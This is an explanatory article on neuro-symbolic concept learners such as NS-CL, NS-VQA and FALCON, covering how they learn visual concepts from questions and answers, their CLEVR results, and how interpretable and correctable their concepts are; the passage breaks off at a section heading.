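# Neuro-symbolic concept learners: whether their concepts can be understood, corrected and acted on

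## What a neuro-symbolic concept is and what is claimed for it

A neuro-symbolic concept learner is a computer system that uses neural networks to recognise things such as "red", "left of" or "holding", and explicit programs or logical rules to reason about them. It belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, a family of methods that combines these two older traditions. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), neural networks learn well from noisy and partial data but often lack explicit reasoning, while symbolic systems reason soundly over predefined symbols and rules but are brittle when information is incomplete. Researchers have built concept learners that answer questions about pictures, videos and three-dimensional scenes, and others that turn instructions in ordinary language into robot movements. Their designers also hope that people can read the system's reasoning and correct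 it, and that a robot can plan with the same concepts.

### Vectors, symbols, programs and grounding

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Between input and output, the network turns an image, or one object in it, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. After successful training, arrows for similar things tend to point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors are hard to read because their individual numbers need not mean anything a person could name.

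A symbol is a token, such as the word "orange", whose shape has nothing to do with what it stands for. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) defines a symbol system as one in which explicit rules combine such tokens purely by their shape, and the whole can be interpreted systematically. A thermostat that starts the furnace below 70 degrees is not a symbol system, because the rule it follows isn't contained anywhere in it. A program such as "filter orange, then count" meets the definition because it is a sequence of explicit operations, which fixed code called the executor runs in order. The system's programs are built from a small set of these operations, called a domain-specific language.

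Grounding is the link between a symbol and the things it picks out. Harnad illustrates the lack of it with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads only to more meaningless symbols. The same problem arises for an executor, which can filter by "orange" and count the results whether or not anything ties the token to orange objects. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to learned detectors that pick out members of a category from sensory input, with neural networks as a natural candidate for the learning. Concept learners do something close to this. However, Harnad also warned against treating reasoning as a self-contained module that only needs to be connected to a camera, and a concept learner with a separate executor looks rather like that arrangement.

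### The definition, with two examples

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, define a neuro-symbolic concept as a triple:

$$c = \langle \text{parameters},\ \text{program},\ \text{neural networks} \rangle$$

The parameters are open places for the objects that the concept is about. The program names the operation to perform on them. The neural part, which may be a whole network or a single vector, does the recognising. For "orange" the triple is:

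$$\textbf{orange} = \langle \{x\},\ \textit{filter}(x, \text{ORANGE}),\ \{\text{ORANGE}\} \rangle$$

Here ORANGE in capitals is a vector that the system has learned, and *filter* tests whether object *x* resembles it. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, the system on which the definition builds, do this in three steps. A small network maps the object's vector into a space reserved for one attribute, in this case colour. The system then takes the cosine similarity between the result and ORANGE. Finally it shifts and rescales the similarity with two constants, $\gamma$ and $\tau$, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

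$$p(x \text{ is orange}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos(\text{ColourOf}(x), \text{ORANGE}) - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.1. An object with similarity 0.8 gets $\sigma(3)$, a probability of about 0.95, and an object with similarity 0.3 gets $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12. In a scene with four objects, *filter* returns four probabilities, and the next operation in the program takes them as input.

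A relation needs two open places:

$$\textbf{left-of} = \langle \{x, y\},\ \textit{relate}(x, y, \text{LEFT-OF}),\ \{\text{LEFT-OF}\} \rangle$$

The operation *relate* compares the vector LEFT-OF with the vector for a pair of objects. The 2019 system makes the pair's vector by joining the two objects' vectors end to end. Their order matters, so left-of(*x*, *y*) can come out true while left-of(*y*, *x*) comes out false. Each object's vector also includes features of the whole image, because a tightly cropped picture of a cup does not show where the cup is.

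Concepts of this form can be combined to represent a phrase without training a detector for it. For example, "the orange cylinder left of the bottle" becomes orange(*x*) and cylinder(*x*) and bottle(*y*) and left-of(*x*, *y*). Every parameter and output has a type, such as object, event or integer, so only concepts with matching types can be combined. Verbs such as "put left of" have the same form, plus a robot controller and some conditions.

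A neuro-symbolic concept learner uses vectors and neural networks for recognition, and ordinary deterministic code for operations such as *filter* and *count*. Mao and colleagues contrast this with neural module networks, an earlier design in which the operations are themselves small neural networks, so a module named "count" learns to count only through training. In a neuro-symbolic concept learner, the counting operation is correct by construction, and errors of meaning can arise only in the vectors or in the translation of a question into a program.

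### Two other things called concepts

Much of the evidence about correcting a system through its concepts comes from a simpler design, the concept bottleneck model. This classifier first predicts human-named concepts and then computes its final answer, the label, from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as $f(g(x))$, where a network *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept values and a label predictor *f* receives only those values. In one of their applications, the input is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is a grade of osteoarthritis. In the other, the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the label is one of 200 bird species. Each training example includes the correct concept values as well as the correct label.

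A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one value and let *f* recompute the grade. This kind of correction is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues lost little accuracy by using the bottleneck. On birds, their best version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network of the same kind, and on knees it did slightly better than the ordinary network.

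A bottleneck concept is typically a name attached to one number that describes the whole image. It takes no arguments, so it can't specify which two objects a relation like "left of" applies to. Bottleneck models usually predict the label with learned weights rather than a program. Still, *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works, treats the concept bottleneck model as a constrained case of the neuro-symbolic approach, and finds the boundary between them increasingly fuzzy as newer models compute labels with logic or programs. Results on bottleneck models are therefore relevant to how a neuro-symbolic concept's value leads to a decision, but less relevant to relations and multi-step programs.

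Other researchers look for concepts in a trained network that was not designed around them. To find "striped" in an image classifier, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, run pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and record the activity of one layer. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of recordings. The vector at right angles to the dividing boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. To test whether the answer "zebra" depends on stripes, they calculate the share of zebra pictures for which moving the layer's activity slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score. Because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, they repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts for which this share differs reliably from one half.

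Sparse autoencoders, a more recent tool, find directions in a network's activity without being given any names, and people then interpret them. The mathematics of these approaches overlaps heavily. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats bottleneck concepts and sparse-autoencoder features as solutions to one problem under different constraints, and ORANGE is also a direction in a vector space. The approaches differ in what depends on the direction. The program "filter orange, then count" cannot run without ORANGE, whereas deleting the concept activation vector for stripes leaves the classifier unchanged, because that vector is only used to measure the classifier.

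### The argument for such concepts

The case for reading, correcting and planning with neuro-symbolic concepts is spread over many papers. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The system computes its decision by explicit steps from concept values.
2. Each concept picks out what its name says.
3. Changing a concept value changes the decision as the concept's meaning requires.
4. People can use this to decide better or to correct the system.
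5. The same concepts can state the goals, conditions and effects of actions.

The first premise holds largely by construction. Mao and colleagues made the 2019 executor symbolic and deterministic, and they conclude that it leaves a "transparent execution trace", in which one can look up which objects passed the filter for "orange" and with what probability. Some neuro-symbolic systems leave no such trace. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe designs that use logical rules only as a penalty during training, after which the network produces its answers directly, without the rules. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) considers a system with explicit steps interpretable by design only if its symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and its symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic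 parts. An explanation read off the steps accurately describes the symbolic reasoning but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

So the second premise matters a great deal, and the system's design does not guarantee it. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for either one. The car still stops every time it should, but the explanation "I stopped for a red light" is false whenever the cause was a pedestrian. Training usually checks only the label, here "stop" or "go", so it does not penalize this confusion. Marconato and colleagues list obedience to rules, reusable concepts and interpretability as benefits of these systems, and they hold that the last two depend on correct grounding. A system with bad grounding still obeys its rules, but only in a formal sense, because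 the rules apply to the concept values and not to what is actually on the road.

The third premise concerns only the model's decision. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not a fact in the world. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's value for "swelling" may well improve the grade it predicts, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis. The premise can still fail in two ways. First, Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to give meaningful results if the predicted concepts do not match the true ones. Second, the concept values may carry extra information about the input, a fault known as leakage, and the label predictor can come to rely on that information instead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that leakage damages both the interpretation of the concepts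 and the effect of interventions.

The fourth premise is about people, so no fact about a system's architecture can establish it. Knab and colleagues found few user studies of bottleneck models. These studies often test whether the concept names make sense to users, which is easier to show than that the concepts help users make better decisions or find faults. Claims about debugging often rest on simulated users.

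The fifth premise can hold without the fourth, since a robot could plan well with concepts that nobody inspects, but it requires the second. In the scheme of Mao and colleagues, "put left of" requires that the robot hold the object beforehand and that left-of(*x*, *y*) be true afterwards. If the detector for "left of" is wrong, the robot's own check will count a failed placement as a success.

In the abstract of their February 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu list four advantages of neuro-symbolic concepts: learning from little data, generalising to new combinations, learning new concepts continually, and transferring concepts to new tasks without retraining. The article's evidence is mainly about these four. Near the end, they name interpretability and controllability among further advantages "that we have not fully discussed in this paper", and refer readers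 to other work.

Some of the evidence still bears indirectly on the five premises. A vector for "box" that the system learned from questions, and that still finds boxes when the task changes to image retrieval, probably tracks boxes, at least in scenes of the same kind. This is evidence for the second premise. The article also reports that visual concepts transferred from pictures to robot manipulation, which offers some support for the fifth. But a system can learn quickly and transfer well without anyone reading a trace or overwriting a value, so these results do not test the third and fourth premises.

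## How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner learns from questions and answers

A vector such as ORANGE is useful only if it points the same way as the vectors of orange objects. The 2019 Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL) learns such vectors from pictures, English questions about them, and the right answers, without anyone marking which objects are orange. Mao and colleagues compare the system with a person who knows no colour words and sees one picture of a red cube and another of a green cube. If told that the answer to "What's the color of the object?" is "red" for the first and "green" for the second, the person can work out which word goes with which appearance.

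The system has to use the same answers to learn both what "red" looks like and which operations a question calls for. A mistake in either can produce a wrong answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which one was wrong. Much of the training procedure is designed to deal with this problem.

### The CLEVR pictures and questions

Most of the experiments use CLEVR, a dataset of simple computer-generated scenes. Johnson, Li and colleagues built it to find out which kinds of reasoning question-answering systems fail at (*CLEVR*, 2016). The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

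The dataset has 100,000 images, 70,000 of them for training, and almost a million questions. Each image shows three to ten objects. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. The four spatial relations are left, right, in front and behind. In everyday speech these words depend heavily on context, so Johnson and colleagues defined them geometrically. One object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, as projected onto the ground.

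A generator writes the questions from 90 templates. Each question comes with a program that gives the right answer when run on the true description of the scene. For "How many red things are there?" the program picks out the red objects and counts them. The generator rejects questions that have no unique referent, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" in a scene with several such cubes. It also evens out the distribution of answers, so that guessing from the wording alone helps little.

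Johnson and colleagues warned against treating accuracy on CLEVR as an end in itself, because a hand-crafted system with built-in knowledge of this small world might do well on it and fail on real images. They also found that a system can reach the right answer without getting every step right. In one scene, all the large objects to the left of any cylinder were also cylinders, so a system could start from the wrong cylinder and still name the right shape. In another, the purple cube "in front of the yellow metal sphere" was also the only purple cube in the front half of the picture, so a system could find it without comparing any positions.

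### From a picture and a question to a program

NS-CL first uses an object detector, Mask R-CNN, to draw a box around every object in the picture. A second network computes a vector $o_i$ for each object *i* from both the region inside the box and the whole picture. Small networks, which Mao and colleagues call "operators", then map $o_i$ into separate spaces for colour, shape, size and material. The concept vectors lie in these spaces too, so CUBE, SPHERE and CYLINDER are three directions in the shape space.

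The previous section gave the formula for "orange" in its simple form. The full version in the appendix of the 2019 paper is:

$$\Pr[\text{object } i \text{ is red}] = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{a} b_a^{\text{red}} \cdot \frac{\cos\big(u^a(o_i),\, v^{\text{red}}\big) - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $u^a$ is the operator for attribute *a*, and $v^{\text{red}}$ is the concept vector for "red". The weights $b_a^{\text{red}}$ add up to 1 and encode which attribute the concept belongs to. If all the weight for "red" is on colour, only the colour term remains and the formula reduces to the simple one. The system scores each concept separately, so an object's probabilities for "red" and "blue" need not add up to 1.

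For a relation such as "right of", the same kind of comparison produces a table with one probability for every ordered pair of objects. For "same colour", the system compares the two objects' vectors in the colour space with each other, so it needs no concept vector.

The question takes a different route. Consider an example from the paper: "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?" A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, compresses the question into one vector. From that vector a small network picks the outermost operation, *Query*, and another picks the concept word that goes with it, "color". A further network then produces a new vector for the rest of the question, and the procedure repeats. It yields *Filter* with "cube", *Relate* with "right", *Filter* with "red matte", and finally *Scene*, which stands for all the objects. Together these operations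 make a nested program:

$$\text{Query}(\text{Color},\ \text{Filter}(\text{Cube},\ \text{Relate}(\text{Right},\ \text{Filter}(\text{Red matte},\ \text{Scene}))))$$

The executor runs the program starting with the innermost operation. It finds the red matte object, selects everything to the right of it, keeps the cube and reads the cube's colour.

The parser learns little about individual words. Hand-written rules pick out the concept words in a question, using a list that the designers already had for CLEVR, and each concept corresponds to exactly one word. The parser receives only the word's type (object property, relation or attribute), so it treats "red" and "purple" identically and can handle a question with a colour word that did not appear in its training. Anything the system learns about redness is therefore in its visual part.

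### Running a program on a three-object scene

The domain-specific language for CLEVR has 13 operations. *Filter* returns a list with each object's probability of belonging to the filtered set, rather than a definite set of objects.

For example, a scene might contain a red sphere with a blue cube to its right and a green cube to its left, and the question might be "What is the colour of the cube right of the red object?" The system might give the sphere, the blue cube and the green cube probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.10 for "red" and 0.03, 0.96 and 0.94 for "cube". These scores are invented, but the rules that combine them come from the paper.

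| Step | Rule | Red sphere | Blue cube | Green cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scene* | every object gets 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Filter* red | smaller of the incoming value and p(red) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Reduce to one object | odds, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.991 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| *Relate* right | weighted sum over possible reference objects | 0.055 | 0.898 | 0.080 |
| *Filter* cube | smaller of the incoming value and p(cube) | 0.030 | 0.898 | 0.080 |
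| Reduce to one object | odds, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.003 | 0.987 | 0.010 |

The third step is needed because *Relate* takes a single object as its input. "The red object" implies there is exactly one, so the executor converts the list into probabilities that add up to 1. It turns each value *p* into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and divides each of these by their total. The odds here are 19, 0.053 and 0.111, so the sphere's probability is 0.991.

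*Relate* needs the table of pairs. Suppose the probability that the blue cube is to the right of the red sphere is 0.90, that it is to the right of itself 0.05, and that it is to the right of the green cube 0.97. The executor weights these by how likely each object is to be "the red object":

$$0.991 \times 0.90 + 0.003 \times 0.05 + 0.006 \times 0.97 \approx 0.898$$

The other two entries in that row come from the same calculation with their own scores.

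*Query* then finds the colour. For each object, it divides every colour score by the sum of that object's colour scores. If the blue cube has 0.05 for red, 0.93 for blue and 0.06 for green, and these are the only colours in the vocabulary, blue gets 0.93/1.04, or 0.894. The executor averages these values over the three objects, using the last row of the table as weights. With similar scores for the other two objects, the result is 0.883 for "blue", 0.065 for "green" and 0.052 for "red", so the system answers "blue".

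The remaining operations follow the same pattern. *Intersection* takes the smaller of two values and *Union* the larger. *Exist* returns the largest value in a list and *Count* returns the sum. For the list that "red" produced above, the count is 1.10, which isn't a whole number. To test whether two sets are equally large, the executor applies a smooth function to the difference *d* between their counts:

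$$\Pr[\text{equal}] = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.5 - |d|}{0.125}\right)$$

A difference of 0 gives 0.98 and a difference of 1 gives 0.02. Mao and colleagues therefore call the executor "quasi-symbolic". Its rules are fixed and deterministic, but during training it works with degrees of membership, and small errors across many objects can add up in a count. After training, one can replace the probabilities with definite values and run the program as ordinary code.

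### Training

The reason for all these soft operations is that they let a wrong answer correct the vectors. Training maximises the probability of the right answer *A* to a question about scene *S*, averaged over the programs *P* that the parser might produce:

$$\max_{\Theta_v,\,\Theta_s}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\Pr\big[A = \text{Executor}(\text{Perception}(S;\Theta_v),\,P)\big]\Big]$$

$\Theta_v$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the visual part, including the concept vectors, and $\Theta_s$ for those in the parser.

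The visual part learns by gradient descent. In the example, "blue" got a probability of 0.883. A computer can calculate how that probability would change if each score in the chain were slightly higher or lower, and from that, how it would change with each number in the vectors. It then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that makes "blue" more likely. The exact rules determine which vectors the correction reaches. The second *Filter* step took the smaller of 0.898 and 0.96 as the value for the blue cube, so the correction through that entry changes the vector RIGHT but not CUBE.

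If the right answer had been "green", the same procedure would push the blue cube's colour towards green and also push RIGHT towards objects on the left, although at most one of these was at fault. The mistake might also have been in the program.

Gradient descent can't train the parser directly, because there is no halfway point between choosing *Filter* and choosing *Relate*. Mao and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from trial and error. The parser samples a program, the executor runs it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then raises the probability of the rewarded programs. Because random sampling rarely finds a long correct program, Mao and colleagues add an exhaustive search at a later stage. With the visual part held fixed, the search runs every valid program for a question and keeps those that give the right answer,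 which are then used as if they were annotated programs.

Some of the surviving programs give the right answer by luck. For example, "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" may be the same object in one scene. Mao and colleagues weight each surviving program by the probability that the parser already gives it. A lucky program will fail in some other scene and get no update there, while the correct one keeps being reinforced. This works only if the training scenes are varied enough for the two programs to give different answers. A similar condition applies to the concepts.

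A curriculum, which orders the training material from easy to hard, keeps the two kinds of error apart. It has four stages:

1. The system learns object properties from short questions such as "What is the shape of the red object?"
2. It learns relations and simple parsing, with the operators and vectors for object properties frozen.
3. It learns to parse complex questions, with the whole visual part frozen. The program search belongs to this stage.
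4. All parts train together.

The number of objects per scene also rises during training, from three to ten. When Mao and colleagues dropped this gradual increase, the visual part did about as well as random guessing, even on the easiest questions. The joint training did not converge when they dropped the ordering by question complexity.

The first stage also makes the task much closer to concept supervision than the phrase "learning from questions and answers" suggests. If a scene contains one red object and the answer to a question about its shape is "cube", that answer is practically a label on the object. Most CLEVR questions are about a concept or the number of objects that have it. A driving system that learns only from "stop" and "go" gets far less information about its concepts.

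### Neural module networks and NS-VQA

Two slightly older designs help show what the soft executor contributes. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) also assembles a different sequence of operations for each question, but it builds the sequence from learned modules that pass each other a heatmap over the image. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules highlight the red regions and the circles. Another shifts the circles' highlight upwards, the next combines it with the red regions, and the last checks whether anything remains. An off-the-shelf grammar parser determines the arrangement of the modules.

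Andreas and colleagues describe their approach as "crucially not logical", because everything before the final answer is continuous. They also combine the modules' output with the prediction of a separate network that receives only the question and can predict "brown" for the colour of a bear, so the heatmaps don't account for the whole answer. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the off-the-shelf parser with a learned one, and its model made nearly 50% fewer errors on CLEVR than the best attention-based models of the time.

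NS-VQA, by contrast, first turns the picture into a table of less than 100 bytes that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018, *Neural-Symbolic VQA*). Ordinary Python code then runs the program on this table. Because the table holds definite values, no gradient can pass from a wrong answer back to the visual network, so Yi and colleagues had to train that network on 4,000 images with every object's outline and attributes marked. They trained the parser on 270 questions with annotated programs, then improved it through REINFORCE. The system's accuracy was 99.8% with 270 annotated questions and 74.4% with only 90.

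| | Learned module networks | NS-VQA | NS-CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed between operations | heatmaps over the image | definite objects and values | a probability for each object |
| Operations | learned | fixed code | fixed code |
| Annotated programs | 700,000 | 270 | none |
| Annotated images | none | 4,000 with outlines and attributes | 4,000 with boxes |
| Accuracy on CLEVR | 88.8% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

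The accuracy for Hu and colleagues' learned module networks comes from Mao and colleagues' comparison. NS-CL is about one percentage point less accurate than NS-VQA, but it needs no attribute labels and no programs.

Learning from answers can be an advantage when annotations are noisy. On scenes from the game Minecraft, where objects often hide one another, NS-CL reached 93.3% accuracy and NS-VQA reached 87.7%. Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to poorly placed boxes, which gave NS-VQA's visual network wrong labels to learn from.

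### Results in 2019

In most experiments, Mao and colleagues trained NS-CL on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of CLEVR's training images, with 20 questions each. They compared it mainly with two neural systems, TbD and MAC. TbD descends from the module networks and learns from 700,000 annotated programs. MAC is an attention-based network that uses no explicit programs.

With all the training images, NS-CL scored 99.2%, TbD 99.1% and MAC 98.9%. People score 92.6% on the same kind of questions. With 10% of the images, NS-CL scored 98.9%, while TbD fell to 54.2% and the best variant of MAC to 68.4%. In their 2025 article, Mao and colleagues repeat the 98.9% figure for NS-CL but report a 14% lead over all baselines, presumably because they compare it with different systems.

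NS-CL's advantage over TbD and MAC seems to come more from its built-in operations for counting and comparing than from its object detector. Mao and colleagues explain that TbD and MAC have to learn these operations from data, whereas NS-CL needs data only for vectors and parsing. When Mao and colleagues gave TbD and MAC the same kind of object features, both did worse than before. Giving them the detector's outlines to guide their attention changed little, and MAC's score of 68.4% already includes this help.

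The accuracy of NS-CL's concepts is better evidence that each one picks out what its name says than the accuracy of its answers. Mao and colleagues checked the concepts' classifications against CLEVR's true scene descriptions and found about 99% correct for all object properties. They also used simple counting questions, such as "How many red objects are there?", which can test systems without separate concepts too. NS-CL answered 98.7% of these correctly, TbD 96.5% and MAC 95.9%. So on test images of the same kind as the training images, "red" and "cube" picked out red things and cubes.

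The system learned spatial relations less well. Mao and colleagues explain that CLEVR has no direct questions about whether one object is left of another, so the system learns these relations only through their effect on other answers. In the original questions, a *Filter* follows every *Relate*, which made the relations even harder to learn. They therefore added a new kind of question, "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?", whose answer depends on the relation alone.

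Mao and colleagues also tested whether the concepts still work outside the training conditions. In one experiment, the system trained only on short questions and scenes with fewer than six objects. It kept an accuracy of 98.8% on scenes of any size with questions of any length, while TbD dropped from 98.8% to 91.9%. Much of this is due to the executor, since a rule such as "take the sum" works for ten objects as well as for three. However, the parser had already trained on the full dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning to parse long questions from short ones. They also left out counting questions about more than six objects, which the baselines could not handle.

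In another experiment, the system trained on images without purple objects and then received 100 images that contained some. Its accuracy on further images of this kind was 93.9%, 4.6 points higher than that of IEP, an earlier system with learned programs, and 6.1 points higher than that of TbD. Here, too, all systems had a parser trained on the full dataset. Many questions about these images don't concern the purple objects, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on the concept "purple" alone. Later work learned concepts from single examples.

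The concepts also carried over to a different task, deciding whether a caption such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" fits a picture. NS-CL got 97.0% right without any further visual training, compared with 68.9% for a conventional network that matches images with text.

#### Swapped colours and shapes

The most revealing test uses CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of the dataset. In condition A, cubes are only grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are only the other four colours. Condition B swaps these colours, so a cube can be red but not grey. Spheres can be any colour in both. A system trained on A should do equally well on B if it has learned to recognise cubes by their shape, but it will fail if it has learned to call grey things cubes.

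Johnson and colleagues found that an attention-based network's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in condition A to 51% in condition B. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, which is more surprising because its visual network had trained on explicit shape labels. Yi and colleagues traced the fault to that network, which had learned to classify shape by colour. When they trained a separate shape classifier on greyscale images, still without using anything from B, accuracy on B rose to 98.4%. With a visual network trained on ordinary CLEVR images, accuracy on B was 99.7%.

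NS-CL scored 98.8% on A and 98.9% on B, but these scores may be weaker evidence than they appear that its concepts of shape and colour are independent. Mao and colleagues report that learning the visual concepts directly on condition A led to the same fault as in NS-VQA. To get their result, they pretrained the attribute operators, froze them, and learned only the concept vectors and the parser on A. They do not say what data they used for the pretraining, as a reader pointed out in published notes soon after the paper appeared. If they used ordinary CLEVR images, where every shape occurs in every colour, the operators had already learned to separate shape from colour. The 98.9% would then show that the system can use biased examples to find the direction for "cube" in a good shape space, but not that it can learn such a space from them.

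#### Natural images

Mao and colleagues also tested NS-CL on VQS, a set of everyday photographs with questions for which people had marked the relevant regions. With 18 candidate answers to choose from, NS-CL got 44.3% right, compared with 43.9% for a simple network that scores each combination of image, question and answer, and 46.2% for MAC. The large advantage from CLEVR disappeared. NS-CL also needed more outside help than on CLEVR. An existing grammar parser supplied the programs, and the concept vectors started from word vectors that other researchers had computed from text. These 2019 figures don't measure what current systems can do with photographs, but they show how much of the success on CLEVR depended on a small vocabulary, clearly separated objects and questions that fit the 13 operations.

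### What people supplied by hand

The paper describes NS-CL as learning "without explicit supervision" on concepts, words or parsing. That is accurate for the labels it names, since nobody marked an object as red or wrote out a program for the parser. The designers supplied a good deal in other forms:

- **The operations.** People wrote the domain-specific language and the code for all 13 operations. The system can learn a new colour, but it can't learn a new way of reasoning, and for Minecraft Mao and colleagues had to add two operations, one of them for finding the closest object.
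- **The objects.** The detector trained on 4,000 generated CLEVR images with a box around each object. The system therefore never had to discover what counts as one thing.
- **The concept words.** People specified which words name concepts and whether each is a property, a relation or an attribute.
- **The order of the questions.** The curriculum sorts questions by the depth of their programs. The parser doesn't see these programs, but whoever does the sorting has to know something about them.
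- **The attribute operators in the swapped-colours test.** They were already trained and stayed fixed.

The network that computes the object vectors had also been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but this made little difference. When the network started from random values instead, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 98.2%, and only the shape concepts got noticeably worse.

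This affects how far the results generalize, though it isn't a flaw in the system's engineering. A concept learner for a hospital or a kitchen would need its own operations, detector and vocabulary, and there may be no set of short questions that isolates one concept at a time.

### Reading the execution trace

The executor leaves a trace for every answer, and Mao and colleagues give several examples of what can be learned from it. One question was about the big box left of "the blue metal cylinder", and execution stopped at the first step because no object passed the filter. The cylinder's scores showed that the system had classified its material as rubber but had got its colour, size and shape right. For a question about "the big metal object" in a scene with more than one, the executor reported an ambiguous reference instead of guessing. In a Minecraft scene, the trace showed that the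 detector had missed a pig behind a tree.

A trace can also show that the model reached a right answer for the wrong reasons, which checking only the answer would miss. In one photograph, NS-CL correctly answered a question about a cake but had selected a dish instead.

However, the trace can show only that an object scored 0.96 for "cube", not which features of the image produced that score. In NS-VQA, for example, the record for a grey cube before the colours were swapped would have contained the correct entry "cube", with a correct program and a correct answer, although the classifier had relied on the colour. The object vectors in NS-CL also include features of the whole picture, so a score for "metal" could in principle depend on neighbouring objects. RIGHT could respond partly to an object's position in the image rather than its position relative to the other object. To find out, one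 has to vary the shape while keeping the colour fixed, or move one object while the other stays in place, and check whether the score changes with the property the concept is named after.

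## New concepts, open vocabularies and other kinds of data

NS-CL's fixed list of concept words is too restrictive for a system that must keep learning after release, because people will use words its designers did not foresee. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups, often including designers of NS-CL, found ways to add concepts later or to compile the list automatically. Each system replaced some hand-made parts and kept others.

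### A new concept from one example

NS-CL was given 100 images containing purple objects before it was tested on such objects. In *FALCON*, Mei, Mao and colleagues (2022) built a system that can learn a new concept from a single image and a few sentences. The image comes with a description such as "the object left of the yellow cube is red", in which only "red" is new. An executor like NS-CL's uses the known concepts to find the object. A further sentence, such as "red is a kind of colour", relates the new concept to known ones. This sentence matters a great deal because a single red cube doesn't show whether the new word refers to colour, shape or material.

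FALCON represents a concept as a box in a space of many dimensions, where NS-CL would use a direction. An object is a box so tiny that it is practically a point, and it has the property "red" if it lies inside the box for "red". The probability that one box *a* falls under another box *b* is the share of *a*'s volume that *b* covers:

$$\Pr[b \mid a] = \frac{\text{volume}(a \cap b)}{\text{volume}(a)}$$

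Suppose that in two dimensions the box for "vireo", a family of songbirds, measures 0.4 by 0.4, and the box for "white-eyed vireo" measures 0.1 by 0.2 and lies inside it. Then the probability that a white-eyed vireo is a vireo is 1, while the probability that a vireo is a white-eyed vireo is the ratio of the boxes' areas, 0.02/0.16, or 0.125. Cosine similarity can't represent this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

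In training, FALCON first learns a set of base concepts from questions and answers, much as NS-CL does. It then practises learning new concepts while the base concepts stay fixed. Two neural networks adjust each of several random boxes, one using the related concepts and the other using the example. FALCON keeps the box that fits the example best, uses it to answer questions, and trains the two networks on the errors in its answers.

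On photographs of bird species that were absent from training, FALCON answered 81.3% of questions correctly after one example of each species, and 76.4% without the extra sentences. MAC, the attention-based network from the comparison with NS-CL, got 73.9% with the sentences. When Mei and colleagues replaced the boxes with directions compared by cosine similarity, FALCON's accuracy fell to 68.4%. The sentences helped most on CLEVR, where they raised FALCON's accuracy from 68.5% to 88.4%, while MAC gained only 0.2 points. Mei and colleagues also tested examples that always shared a second unfamiliar property. As with the swapped colours and shapes, the pictures alone did not show which property the word meant. FALCON still reached 88.3%, because the sentences supplied the missing information.

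On the more varied photographs of the GQA dataset, FALCON got only 56.0% right and MAC 55.0%. The questions asked whether an object had the new concept, so guessing would give about 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Mei and colleagues explain that the boundary of a concept is hard to determine in such complex pictures. The bird questions were easier in this respect because they were only about the bird's category.

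FALCON still depends on a pretrained object detector, pretrained parsers and the fixed operations. Mei and colleagues generated the helpful sentences from annotations and a bird taxonomy, so the experiments don't show what happens when a person gives a vague or mistaken explanation.

### A concept from each word

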